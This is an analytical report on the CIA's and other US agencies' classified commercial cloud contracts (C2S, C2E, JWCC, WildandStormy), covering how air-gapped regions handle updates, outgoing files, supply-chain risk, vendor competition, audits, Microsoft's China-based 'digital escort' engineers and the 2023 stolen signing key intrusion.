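The Intelligence Community's draft calls for staff who have clearances or can get them, including the crews who maintain mechanical equipment. Suppliers would also have to place network specialists in the CIA's security operations center, where staff watch for attacks, and appoint a senior technical expert with authority to act when an insider comes under suspicion.

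The company and the CIA would run a joint insider-threat program under the CIA's oversight. It would monitor both the company's administrators and the agencies' users. Administrators need monitoring because their work gives them unusual powers over the system. Records of their actions must identify the individual, so that nobody can act anonymously through a shared account.

The government grants the clearances, and the company hires and manages the people who hold them. Vetting removes some risky candidates, and monitoring may catch a cleared employee who later turns to spying, but neither can rule out spying. The draft's definition of an insider threat also includes unwitting harm.

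### Encryption keys

Encryption protects files if somebody steals a disk or copies storage without authorization, because the data cannot be read without the key. If an agency manages the keys, the company's storage technicians can replace a failed disk without being able to read it.

Palmer says that Google's customers can manage their own encryption keys, in key storage that meets a federal standard. Google still supplies the software that handles the keys and the machines that use them. An application also normally has to decrypt information before using it, so encrypted storage offers little protection against an intruder who controls the running system.

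The CIA evidently gave this subject a lot of attention. The draft refers to a separate document containing 49 security requirements. Twelve concern encryption and keys, the largest group, followed by 11 on monitoring and record-keeping.

When equipment that has held classified or sensitive information is retired, the company must dispose of it under the CIA's rules or hand it over to be destroyed.

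### Agencies sharing a region

A classified region is what the draft calls a community cloud, one that many organizations share but only members of a particular community may join. The CIA does not want everyone at the other 17 agencies to be able to read its files, even if they all hold Top Secret clearances.

Inside the region, software called a hypervisor divides each physical server into virtual machines and controls their access to the processor and memory. This lets two agencies use the same server without seeing each other's work. The company manages the hypervisor, as it did under C2S, but an agency can still expose its own data by configuring its accounts badly.

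This layer is weaker than the air gap because it is software running on shared equipment. The draft calls for "proven logical separation", but part of the proof it relies on is indirect. Its glossary treats certification under FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for encryption modules, as grounds for high confidence that a hypervisor keeps its virtual machines apart. A certificate is useful evidence that the encryption is sound, but it doesn't directly test whether a user of one virtual machine could break into another.

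In 2026, defense contractors gained access to the same AWS Secret regions that the Pentagon uses, MeriTalk reported. Northrop Grumman was the first. Within these regions, AWS therefore now has to keep a contractor's designs from both the contractor's competitors and government users who don't need to see them. This is a limited precedent for protecting a company's secrets in a classified cloud, since those secrets are also government-classified and the contractor already works under government security rules.

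### Keeping up with the public cloud

The CIA wanted its copy to keep up with the commercial cloud. The draft calls this technical parity, which means offering equivalent functions by adding the new services the government considers most useful and keeping existing ones on the same versions and patches as the commercial cloud.

An earlier briefing for suppliers, the Intelligence Community's *IC Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) Industry Day* (2019), set a target of installing new services that the agencies prioritized at every classification level within three months of commercial release. A supplier could also meet the target by handing over complete security documentation within the three months, even if the agencies were still waiting for the service. The briefing allowed 180 days for a supplier's first service at Secret and 270 days at Top Secret.

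Providers have aimed to offer the same services in their classified regions as in their commercial ones, but the two have not always matched. Oracle said in 2022 that it had designed its classified regions to deliver identical services, but when it won its intelligence community authorization the following year, it had a little over 50 services available on Top Secret networks, with more to come. Microsoft opened its Top Secret cloud with just over 60 services, fewer than it had at Secret. AWS also expanded its Secret region in stages, adding 11 accredited services in one later expansion.

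Matching the commercial cloud also makes it harder to keep the classified region separate, because each new service or patch comes from outside and somebody has to approve it and bring it across. Refusing these updates would not be safer for long, because the region would keep running software with flaws that the company had already fixed elsewhere.

### How an update gets in

Two documents together give a fair picture of how a Google engineer's fix to the company's storage software would reach a classified region, although an individual agency may add its own steps. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how customers bring software into its disconnected cloud, and the 2020 draft describes the approvals that the CIA wanted from its suppliers.

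1. Google publishes the new version on its ordinary, internet-connected cloud. It comes with a checksum, a short string of characters calculated from the contents of the file. If anything in the file changes, so should the checksum.

2. A routine correction follows the maintenance plan that the supplier has given the government, which covers patches and other changes. An entirely new service needs a security assessment. The CIA decides which services to assess first, considering how badly the agencies need them, how complete the supplier's documents are, and whether the supplier has enough people to support the work.

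3. Somebody downloads the software onto a computer outside the closed network and copies it to a portable drive.

4. Security staff inspect the drive and its contents before it goes in. This is the controlled transfer, and the government sets the rules for it.

5. Staff inside the region copy the software onto a local machine and calculate the checksum again. If it matches, they have the file that Google published.

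6. They install the update in stages, so that the service keeps running while individual machines restart.

The checksum shows that nobody altered the software on its way from Google to the region, but not that the software was harmless when Google published it. The checksum would still match if an intruder had tampered with the software inside the company before publication.

According to Palmer, Google tries to secure that earlier stage by following a framework called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, which sets out how to protect software while a company is building it and how to record where each finished piece came from. The company takes these precautions before government inspectors see the software. The inspectors may catch a problem that the company missed, but they are examining a finished product in limited time. The classified region's security therefore depends partly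 on the security of an ordinary software business.

### How a file gets out

Now suppose the update fails, and a cleared technician wants to send an error log to the engineer who wrote the update. The engineer works in a commercial office and has no clearance. The log may be only a few pages long, but it would be going from a Top Secret system to an unclassified one.

Inspectors check files entering the classified region mainly for anything that might do harm. When files leave, they also have to check what the files might reveal. A log can contain users' names, document titles, or fragments of whatever the system was processing when it failed, so a technician cannot clear it just because it looks routine.

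The Intelligence Community's draft describes each network as accredited to protect information up to a particular classification, so a file can move to a lower network only if its contents belong at that level. Generally, an authorized reviewer checks the contents and the classification markings, removes anything that must stay, and approves or refuses the release. Staff then move the approved copy by an authorized route and keep a record of it. The partition and the air gap leave the technician no ordinary way to skip the review by emailing the log or copying it into a commercial account.

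If the reviewer refuses, the company can still fix the fault. The draft asks suppliers for cleared developers as well as cleared support staff, so one who knows the software may be able to come in and read the log. Because the classified region is a copy, engineers may also be able to recreate the fault on the commercial side using harmless data. They then write a new correction and send it in by the same route as the first.

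The controls on outgoing files also limit the damage if the controls on incoming software fail. A spy who got malicious code into the region would still need a way to get information out. The outgoing controls don't prevent sabotage, because code can delete or corrupt files without sending anything back.

### What the two clouds still share

Source code is the most obvious thing the classified region shares with the commercial cloud. A flaw in the company's public storage service is probably present in the classified version too, and the fix may arrive there later. The air gap greatly reduces the number of people who could exploit the flaw in the meantime. Sharing code also has an advantage, because a public cloud's many customers will run into faults that a small, secret system might not expose for years.

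Some of the code comes from other companies. Google's air-gapped cloud uses open-source components, including a version of the Linux operating system. AWS opened a marketplace in its Secret region with 170 products from 30 outside software vendors. These products are useful to the agencies, but each vendor is another company whose security the government has to consider.

The hardware has a similar history. Google buys servers from outside manufacturers and has them shipped to the site in finished racks. Palmer says a specialist team looks for vulnerabilities in "select components", which implies that it does not examine every part. The draft asks suppliers to keep pace with new generations of hardware in the public cloud, which makes it hard to maintain a separate line of equipment made for the agencies.

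The CIA responded by asking suppliers for more information about where their hardware and software came from. Nextgov's *New docs outline scope, security requirements for CIA enterprise cloud* (2020) described the new supply chain measures as a main feature of the plan. Suppliers would complete questionnaires on their outside hardware and software vendors, and on subcontractors down to the third level. They would keep the results in a database open to the government, report when they acquired new code, and replace any equipment the government considered a security concern. These measures go well beyond the virus certificate that Amazon narrowed in 2013, but they still rely heavily on vendors knowing their own suppliers and answering truthfully.

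Engineers outside the classified region also help support it. The draft says that the most critical systems may need round-the-clock access to a top level of support, which it defines as "reach back" to the people who develop and engineer the product. Its glossary also defines a set of systems that privileged staff use to administer the commercial cloud, and says that at companies with air-gapped clouds, these systems indirectly support those clouds too. An intruder in these systems would not have a login to the classified region, but might be close to the people and tools that produce its next update.

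Finally, the same executives run both clouds. They decide how much to spend on security, which products to drop and which engineers to assign. The government can exclude a company with unacceptable foreign ownership, but it does not run the business. It also does not want a supplier that works only for the government. To qualify under the draft, a company needed more than three years in the public cloud market, at least $250 million in annual revenue from basic cloud infrastructure, and 100,000 virtual machines running at once in its commercial cloud. A supplier that lost its commercial standing could later be removed from the contract.

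A region can therefore be disconnected from the company's public network and still depend on the company. Google says that its air-gapped cloud does not require a connection to Google Cloud, so a failure on the public side should not stop an analyst from opening a file. If Google stopped supporting the air-gapped cloud, the analyst might notice nothing for weeks, but over the following months newly discovered flaws would go unfixed, failed parts would become harder to replace, and the agency's staff would have to fix problems in software they had not written. The draft requires suppliers to help customers move elsewhere when a contract ends, but the agencies would be moving to another commercial company's cloud and would have to worry about that company's code and suppliers.

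## What changed when the agencies moved from one supplier to several?

In November 2020 the CIA signed up AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM to supply cloud services to the intelligence agencies under C2E, the successor to C2S. AWS was then the only one of the five approved for Top Secret work. Microsoft, Oracle and Google have since gained approval, so the agencies can now choose between suppliers for that work, which they could not do for most of the 2010s. The CIA does not publish what each company has sold, so it is hard to tell how much the agencies use this choice. On the Pentagon's similar contract, for which figures exist, more than half of the money still goes to AWS.

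### Why the CIA wanted more than one cloud

The CIA moved from one cloud supplier to several to increase the agencies' access to innovation and reduce the disadvantages of a single provider, according to the market survey it sent to companies in March 2019. C2S had not failed, and in the same survey the CIA called cloud computing "transformational" and credited it with faster development and better security of the agencies' applications.

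C2S gave the agencies access to AWS's innovations, but if Google, for example, developed a better way to search video, an agency tied to AWS had to wait for AWS to match it.

The CIA's draft requirements for C2E suggest some disadvantages of a single provider, though the agency did not list them. Suppliers would have to adjust their C2E prices within a month of changing their commercial ones, pay significant penalties if the service fell below the promised standard, and help customers leave. A customer with only one supplier has little power to insist on these terms. Gus Hunt, who led the C2S deal, made much the same complaint about sole providers in 2013.

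The decision also came from above the CIA. In 2018 the intelligence community's chief information officer confirmed "cloud diversity" as a goal for all the agencies and kept the CIA as their buyer. By then the agencies had begun to buy some services from other commercial vendors.

Neither the survey nor the Intelligence Community's briefing for suppliers that month claims that several clouds would be harder for a foreign state to break into than one. Adding suppliers could make the agencies' data more secure or less. A flaw in AWS's software would no longer expose everything the agencies held. But each extra supplier brings its own code, staff and vendors, and a foreign intelligence service needs to compromise only one of these to reach whatever that supplier holds.

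### Five companies on one contract

A place on C2E lets a company compete for task orders at fixed prices but does not guarantee much work. The CIA planned a five-year ordering period and two optional five-year extensions, which would take the contract to 2035. It put the value at "tens of billions" of dollars and, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract*, never disclosed an exact ceiling. Even $20 billion would be more than 30 times the C2S maximum, though over a longer period.

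C2E also has a wider scope than C2S, which centered on a single Top Secret copy of Amazon's cloud. It covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work anywhere in the world, including small systems in the field that must keep running when communications fail. The agencies can sponsor outside partners to use it.

The CIA had told suppliers to expect awards by July 2021 but made them about eight months early. Cornillie's *CIA Competing Single-Award Cloud Integration Contract* reported that the agency would not name the winners and that their names became public because the companies confirmed them.

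With five clouds on offer, agencies need help choosing among them and keeping track of accounts and bills that come in five different forms. The CIA wanted a separate contractor to provide this help, under a contract called Cloud Integration and Multi-Cloud Management. The contractor would act as the go-between for agencies and cloud companies, train users, and report regularly on how C2E was performing. Bloomberg Government expected the work to be worth $1 billion to $5 billion over up to seven years. The CIA planned to hire one company, which would have to be able to do at least 60 percent of the work itself.

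The plan therefore kept a single supplier for one important role. Cornillie thought the winner would probably be a systems integrator, a firm that makes other companies' products work together. Such a firm has less reason than AWS or Microsoft to steer agencies toward one cloud, but its detailed knowledge of how all the clouds fit together would make it an attractive target for spies.

### How long the rivals took to reach Top Secret

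When the CIA made its C2E awards, Microsoft's cloud was authorized for data one level below Top Secret, and the other three companies were further behind. The old contract, C2S, ran until 2023, so AWS could keep selling under it while its competitors built Top Secret clouds.

The CIA's draft terms gave a supplier 270 days to open a Top Secret service. In August 2021, 269 days after the CIA announced the awards, Microsoft announced that its service was ready. The 270-day period was due to start somewhat later than the awards, after a review at the beginning of the contract, so Microsoft seems to have met the deadline comfortably. Oracle got its authorization from the intelligence community nearly three years after the awards, and Google almost three and a half years after them. IBM does not appear to have announced an authorization.

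Oracle and Google may not have been late, because the final C2E terms are not public and the deadline may have depended on an agency placing an order. But AWS was the only commercial Top Secret cloud from 2014 to 2021, so every Top Secret application that agencies moved to a commercial cloud in those seven years went to AWS. Agencies then had two options until 2023.

Almost nothing is public about the task orders that followed. Microsoft or Google may have won large, unreported ones. The closest available comparison is the Pentagon, which buys from four of the same companies and publishes more.

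### What the Pentagon's spending suggests

The Pentagon was trying the single-supplier model on a larger scale just as the CIA was leaving it. Its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract would have paid one company up to $10 billion over ten years. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, AWS sued, and the Pentagon canceled it in July 2021 while the case was still in court. Federal News Network attributes the cancellation to pressure over the plan to use one supplier.

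The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, with a ceiling of $9 billion (Demarest, 2022, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*). It covers work at all classification levels, and the four companies compete for each order.

By September 2026 the Pentagon had committed about $1 billion under JWCC, with 55 percent going to AWS, 28 percent to Microsoft, and the rest to Oracle and Google, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). Another data firm's figures, published a month earlier in Washington Technology's *DISA sets release date for follow-on cloud solicitation* (2026), gave AWS about 61 percent and Google 4 percent. In August 2025 a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that task orders had passed $3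 billion. That larger figure was probably the full value of the orders, including money the Pentagon had not yet committed.

AWS therefore leads by a wide margin but is far from holding the whole market. These figures are only a rough guide to the intelligence agencies because they mix classified work with ordinary office computing, and AWS's share of Top Secret work alone could be quite different. They also don't show why AWS leads, which may be because of its head start or because customers prefer its product.

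Smaller suppliers can take a long time to get established even after they win a place on a contract. The Navy did not give Google and Oracle orders to set up basic working environments until December 2025, three years after the JWCC award. In June 2026, it gave each of the four companies a single order covering all the Navy's use of that company's cloud, according to *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (Smith, 2026). The Navy expects this to increase competition and bring larger volume discounts. These aims conflict somewhat, because the Navy would get the biggest discount by sending most of its work to one company.

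In early September 2026, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs JWCC, requested bids by October 6 for a successor contract worth up to $21.6 billion over up to ten years. Only American "hyperscale" companies, those with very large commercial clouds, can bid. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) lists seven tasks for suppliers, one of which is being able to move data and applications in and out in standard formats. Smaller cloud companies, software firms and start-ups will have to compete for a companion contract that DISA expects to award in the third quarter of 2027.

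| Contract | Buyer | Awarded | Suppliers | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2S | CIA, for the agencies | February 2013 | AWS | $600 million |
| JEDI | Pentagon | October 2019, canceled July 2021 | Microsoft | $10 billion |
| C2E | CIA, for the agencies | November 2020 | AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | "Tens of billions" |
| WildandStormy | NSA | July 2021, again February 2022 | AWS | $10 billion |
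| JWCC | Pentagon | December 2022 | AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion |
| JWCC successor | Pentagon | Bids due October 2026 | Open to hyperscale companies | $21.6 billion |

### The NSA picks one supplier anyway

C2E serves the NSA among other agencies, but the NSA wanted its own cloud contract with one company for up to ten years. It asked for bids on this contract, called WildandStormy, about two weeks before the CIA announced the C2E awards. Most of what is known about WildandStormy comes from GAO's *Microsoft Corporation* (2021), the published version of a classified decision on Microsoft's protest.

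The NSA first had each bidder run an NSA program on the bidder's ordinary commercial cloud as a practical test. The program performs a breadth-first search, which starts at one point in a network and visits everything connected to it, then everything connected to those points. An analyst could use the same method to trace a suspect's contacts and the contacts' contacts. Four companies took part in the test, and AWS and Microsoft then submitted written bids.

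The NSA chose AWS in July 2021, although its evaluated price was $482 million, compared with Microsoft's $422 million. One reason was that AWS offered Top Secret regions for the NSA alone, while Microsoft proposed data centers that would also serve other intelligence agencies. The official who made the choice worried that the agencies would compete for machines, and that Microsoft had not explained whose work would come first. Microsoft replied that it had more than enough capacity for all of them. GAO thought the NSA's concern was reasonable.

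The NSA worried about getting enough computing power when it needed it, and GAO's account does not suggest that the NSA feared leaks between agencies. Still, the NSA, a large and demanding customer, was willing to pay more for a package that included a region it did not have to share, even with other agencies whose staff held the same clearances.

GAO upheld Microsoft's protest that October because the NSA had made two mistakes in the technical scoring. The NSA assumed that every new Microsoft service would need DISA's approval before it could reach the Top Secret cloud, but Microsoft's bid did not say so. The NSA also praised AWS for fast connections after comparing two different measurements. AWS had counted only the time light takes to travel through the fiber, while Microsoft had included the delay from network equipment. This made AWS look much faster over similar distances than it would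 have under Microsoft's method.

GAO stressed in its *Statement on Microsoft Bid Protest Decision* (2021) that it had no view on which bid was better. The NSA reevaluated the bids and chose AWS again in February 2022, without publicly explaining how it had done so. Microsoft did not protest a second time. An unnamed source told Federal News Network that more delay would have harmed the NSA and possibly national security. The outlet found the choice "perplexing" after the collapse of JEDI and the CIA's move from one supplier to several.

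Two close US allies have also chosen AWS. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Britain's three main intelligence agencies, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, would keep classified material in an AWS cloud in the UK. In July 2024 the Australian government announced that AWS would build a Top Secret cloud for its defense and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. Both deals look more like C2S than C2E, since each relies on one American company. Their supplier is also subject to another country's laws, a problem the CIA did not have.

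### Why the first supplier keeps an advantage

A cloud company has to build guarded data centers, hire cleared staff and pass government inspections before it can earn anything from Top Secret work. AWS did this with a customer already signed up, a fixed payment for setting up the service and $25 million in guaranteed orders. Unnamed sources complained to Federal News Network that the agencies had supported AWS's classified cloud in this way while its competitors got no help, financial or otherwise. These sources were critics of the NSA's award, and AWS had won C2S in open competition, so "special treatment" seems too strong. Still, later entrants took on more of the risk themselves than AWS had.

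Experience with accreditation also helps a supplier. When Microsoft questioned whether AWS could get its planned WildandStormy buildings accredited, the NSA pointed out that it had already worked with the CIA to accredit AWS's C2S facility.

The same contest shows that a rival can catch up. Microsoft bid with existing data centers and one under construction, and said it could start more than 18 months before the NSA's deadline. AWS had to build its sites from scratch, and told GAO that it had begun construction in November 2020, eight months before it won the contract. Accreditation is therefore a serious obstacle, but a company can overcome it if it has the money to build secure data centers before winning a contract, which few companies do.

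Moving existing work is a separate obstacle that grows over time. If an agency had 10 petabytes of satellite images in AWS's cloud, copying them to Microsoft's over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about three months of continuous transfer, and new images would keep arriving in the meantime.

Moving an agency's applications from Amazon to Microsoft may be harder than copying its data. The applications will have been written to use Amazon's databases, identity system and monitoring tools, and programmers would have to adapt them to Microsoft's. The agency would then need to approve the security of each application on Microsoft's cloud and train its staff to run it there. An agency might well decide that switching isn't worth the trouble, even to a cheaper or better competitor, and its current supplier will know this when they next discuss prices.

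The CIA anticipated that switching clouds could be expensive. In a 2019 survey, it asked companies how to achieve portability, which it defined as being able to move data and run applications on another cloud "at an acceptable cost". The usual answer is to build applications only from parts that every cloud offers. But the CIA also wanted several suppliers because each has inventions that the others lack. If an agency's programmers build an application that depends on one of those inventions, it becomes hard and expensive to move, even though C2E can require suppliers to make leaving possible.

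### A billion dollars in credits

At its Washington conference at the end of June 2026, AWS offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available until October 2030. Agencies earn the credits by moving work from their own data centers to AWS. AWS provides the credits through its existing C2E contract, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). AWS modeled the offer on a 2025 deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. GSA (2025) valued the savings from that deal at up to $1 billion.

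AWS presents the offer as help with the cost of moving to the cloud. It says that twelve years after the CIA's cloud opened, many of the agencies' applications still run on the agencies' own machines, partly because moving them is expensive. An agency may have to pay for both its old data center and the new cloud until the move is complete. Agencies receive the credits only for completed migrations. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the CIA would use the offer.

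Channel Dive was more skeptical, and described AWS as writing large checks to get agencies and contractors onto its cloud. The credits lower the cost of moving to AWS but not the cost of leaving it later. Amazon says they will free agencies from "rigid vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on the suppliers of their old equipment. But an agency that rewrites its applications around Amazon's services could become locked in to Amazon instead.

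Both readings are probably right. The agencies need to retire old systems, and AWS would hardly offer $1 billion unless it expected to earn more than that from the customers who stay. The earlier federal deal seems to have worked for AWS. Dave Levy, who runs its public sector business, said the deal had brought in new agencies and led existing customers to modernize faster.

How much the credits will affect competition depends partly on how much the agencies already spend with each supplier, which is not public. The credits total $1 billion over more than four years, which is a modest discount if the agencies spend several billion dollars a year on cloud services but could decide where most of the remaining work goes if they spend a few hundred million. If the CIA kept to its planned schedule for C2E, the contract's second five-year period will end in late 2030, at about the same time as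 the credits. The CIA will then have to decide whether to extend the contract for its last five years, and by then much more of the agencies' work may be running on AWS.

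## How well have the classified clouds worked, and who says so?

The CIA's and NSA's technology chiefs describe the cloud that Amazon runs for them as a success, and their agencies keep moving work into it. Outsiders can check very little of this. Officials have given most of their praise at Amazon's conferences, and inspectors general's published audits mostly cover the agencies' overall computer security. The best-documented failures happened in unclassified clouds run by Microsoft, which also runs classified regions.

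### Praise from Amazon's stage

In June 2017 John Edwards, then the CIA's chief information officer, told Amazon's public sector conference in Washington that hiring AWS was the "best decision we ever made". He said he would not call any computer system totally invincible, "but this is pretty close", according to Defense One's *CIA's Cloud is 'Pretty Close' to Invincible, CIO Says*. He cited its air gap, its guarded site and extra protections that the CIA and AWS had built together. At the same conference a year later, Sean Roche, a senior official in the CIA's digital directorate, said that the cloud "on its weakest day" was more secure than the older technology, as Defense One's *CIA Official* reported.

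Edwards was well placed to know, because the CIA had tested the cloud before it opened and he, as its chief information officer, would presumably hear about any intrusion that security staff detected. But he could not know about undetected intrusions, and he could hardly have told a conference audience if staff had found one. He was also praising a project he was responsible for.

Roche's claim is easier to believe because it only compares the cloud with agencies' older systems. He described agencies adding new security software to systems that were sometimes decades old and that their own staff did not fully understand. Fortune reported that officials from the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had made a similar point in 2015, at another event that AWS sponsored. They argued that one modern set of infrastructure is simpler than many old data centers and therefore easier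 to defend. A cloud could be more secure than the systems it replaced and still be vulnerable to a capable foreign intelligence service.

The growth figures from 2017 are less impressive than they sound because three years earlier the cloud was only just opening and had almost no users. Edwards said that the agencies' use of the cloud was growing by more than 200 percent a year, and an AWS official said that their computing had grown 1,400 percent, or fifteenfold, in three years. AWS itself says that the agencies still run many of their applications on their own machines.

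In December 2024 the chief information officers of the CIA and NSA appeared with an AWS vice president at the company's annual conference in Las Vegas. La'Naia Jones of the CIA called the relationship "phenomenal" and credited AWS with taking a risk on the original deal, according to Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to 'phenomenal partnership'*. Microsoft, Oracle and Google also had approval for Top Secret work by then, so Jones could compare AWS with its competitors, but she was unlikely to do so at Amazon's own conference. Scott Fear of the NSA said his agency was three or four years into its move to Amazon and was still bringing new data centers online. He could describe the construction and the move, but the NSA had little experience yet of running its most important work there.

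An NSA official had given a drier account that October at a non-Amazon event, a defense intelligence conference in Omaha. Federal News Network's *NSA goes live with 'Hybrid Compute Initiative'* reports that Kron, formerly the agency's deputy chief information officer, said the AWS system had gone live that year and was running core services. These services support hundreds of programs used across the intelligence community and the Defense Department.

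The agencies' purchases are probably better evidence of how well the clouds work than their officials' public statements. The NSA chose AWS twice, the first time even though Microsoft's price was lower, and Britain and Australia have since picked the same company. Governments would be unlikely to do this if the CIA's cloud kept breaking down. But a customer can be pleased with a cloud's speed and features without knowing how well it would withstand a determined attack. A customer that has already moved its data may also stay because leaving is expensive.

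### What the auditors have published

Each intelligence agency has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress. In 2015, the inspector general for the whole intelligence community (IC) started an audit of the move to the shared cloud. The blog emptywheel's *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (2016) quotes the audit plan's warning that a weakness at one agency "may put all IC elements at risk". A survey of ten agencies had suggested that some interpreted the rules differently from others or did not fully understand their responsibilities.

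A single cloud also gives a careless agency more ways to harm the others, which counts against the argument that it is easier to defend. The inspector general was concerned about the customers, and the plan mentions no fault in Amazon's work. The audit was due by the end of 2016.

Later public findings about the NSA also mostly concern the agency as the cloud's customer. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) reports that an outside accounting firm scored the agency's information security program below 4 out of 5 as of May 31, 2025, the minimum to count as effective on a federal scale. The firm made 13 findings and blamed managers for not applying and enforcing security rules consistently. The score covers the whole agency and doesn't measure the AWS cloud specifically. It still matters to the cloud's security because the agency decides who gets an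 account and what each person may open.

Two other NSA findings bear on parts of the boundary, though neither was about a cloud region. The inspector general's first public report described staff using flash drives that nobody had scanned for viruses, according to The Hill's *NSA watchdog finds 'many issues of non-compliance' in agency's data handling*. Scanning portable drives is a basic step in bringing software across an air gap safely. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) described contractors at field sites who were not always at their assigned place of work, and problems with the officials assigned to oversee them. The NSA satisfied the inspectors that it had dealt with the contractor problems. Both findings show the NSA failing to follow its own rules inside its own secure buildings.

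Auditors have examined commercial clouds more directly elsewhere in government. The Pentagon's inspector general found three commercial cloud services with known flaws left unfixed past government deadlines, The Stack reported. A Pentagon technology official objected that some flaws add no risk and that flaws can be addressed without patching. A council of inspectors general reviewed 35 oversight reports on federal clouds from 2014 to 2024 and found recurring security weaknesses, according to MeriTalk.

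In its published decisions on C2S and WildandStormy, GAO ruled on whether the CIA and the NSA scored bids properly. The decisions contain no tests of a working cloud.

Much of the oversight is secret. In late 2015, for example, Congress used a classified annex to a law to order an audit of access to NSA systems. Even the unclassified summaries can be uninformative. The NSA inspector general's report for the six months to March 2025 includes an evaluation that found "Agency Processes" effective, but the report doesn't identify the processes. The public would have no way to tell whether a classified audit of Amazon's regions was favorable or deeply worrying.

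For the same reason, the absence of any reported breach is weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that the public would eventually hear about one serious breach in five. Someone who initially put the chance of a serious breach at 50 percent, and then heard nothing, should still put it at about 44 percent. The agencies would know more than the public, but even they would not know about breaches they had failed to detect.

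### Engineers in China, escorts in America

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US military. ProPublica revealed the practice in July 2025. The Pentagon required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands.

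An engineer in China would take on a support request, such as updating a firewall. An escort in the United States then joined the engineer on an online call and pasted the engineer's commands into the Pentagon's system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who dealt with engineers in China hundreds of times a month. It advertised the job at $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. If an engineer sent a harmful program with a harmless name, escorts "would have no idea", according to Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system.

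Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data and that it had other safeguards, including automated code reviews. ProPublica found no attack through the escorts, but thought it would be difficult to know whether one had occurred.

The systems held the military's most sensitive unclassified data, at Impact Levels 4 and 5, one step below the Secret level. DISA, the Pentagon's technology agency, said that it had escorts in "select unclassified environments", so the case is not known to have involved a classified region. The control of staff failed because Microsoft had split the job between a person with a clearance and a person with the necessary expertise, and the cleared person could not properly check the expert's work.

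Accreditation failed too. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government, but ProPublica obtained a security plan the company had given the Pentagon and found no mention of foreign engineers. A former contractor complained to officials in 2024, and DISA's inspector general closed the case after a preliminary look and passed the information to managers. John Sherman, the Pentagon's former chief information officer, told ProPublica, "I probably should have known about this."

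Within days of the story's publication, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems. ProPublica reported that in August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation, an outside audit, and a letter to Microsoft documenting a "breach of trust". The letter was milder than a formal notice that can lead to the end of a contract. According to ProPublica, new Pentagon rules in September banned staff from adversarial countries, required escorts to understand the technology they supervised, and made companies keep detailed records of each session.

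Congress went further in December. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on access to Pentagon clouds by citizens of countries including China and Russia, even when an American supervises them. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes the ban as covering people based in those countries, which is a slightly different group. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

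The operator of a classified region has to use cleared staff, so this exact arrangement should not arise there. But one of Microsoft's arguments for it applies to classified regions too. Indy Crowley, who presented the company's case to officials, recalled asking one of them whether only US citizens had written the code in products the government already bought from companies such as IBM. The official could not be sure. A classified region also runs code written by a company's ordinary, international workforce. The new law restricts who may have access to the Pentagon's systems, but it may not cover an engineer abroad who writes software that somebody else later installs there.

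A second Microsoft case raises more doubts about the value of government approval. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves clouds for unclassified work, spent years trying to get Microsoft to explain how its GCC High product protects data as it moves between servers. In late 2024, FedRAMP's reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", according to *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026). FedRAMP approved the product anyway, relying partly on outside assessors whom the cloud companies hire.

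Classified regions go through a different process, in which intelligence officials approve the systems that will hold their own agencies' secrets. These officials have more reason to be strict and more power to inspect. Still, an official who badly needs a service may approve it before getting satisfactory answers, and outsiders see only the announcement that it was approved.

### The stolen key

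In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The accounts were in Exchange Online, an email service in Microsoft's commercial cloud, so no classified region was involved.

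The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated major cyber incidents, and Microsoft cooperated with it.

When someone signs in to Microsoft's email, the company's identity system issues a token, which works like a temporary pass. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail servers accept any token with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens without stealing anyone's password.

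Two more failures made the key much more useful to the hackers. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but put this off. The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's system let it work on business and government mail servers too. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

The State Department discovered the theft through an alert its security staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which monitored a log of who was opening mailboxes. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. The company investigated 46 theories about what had happened, including theft by an insider, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

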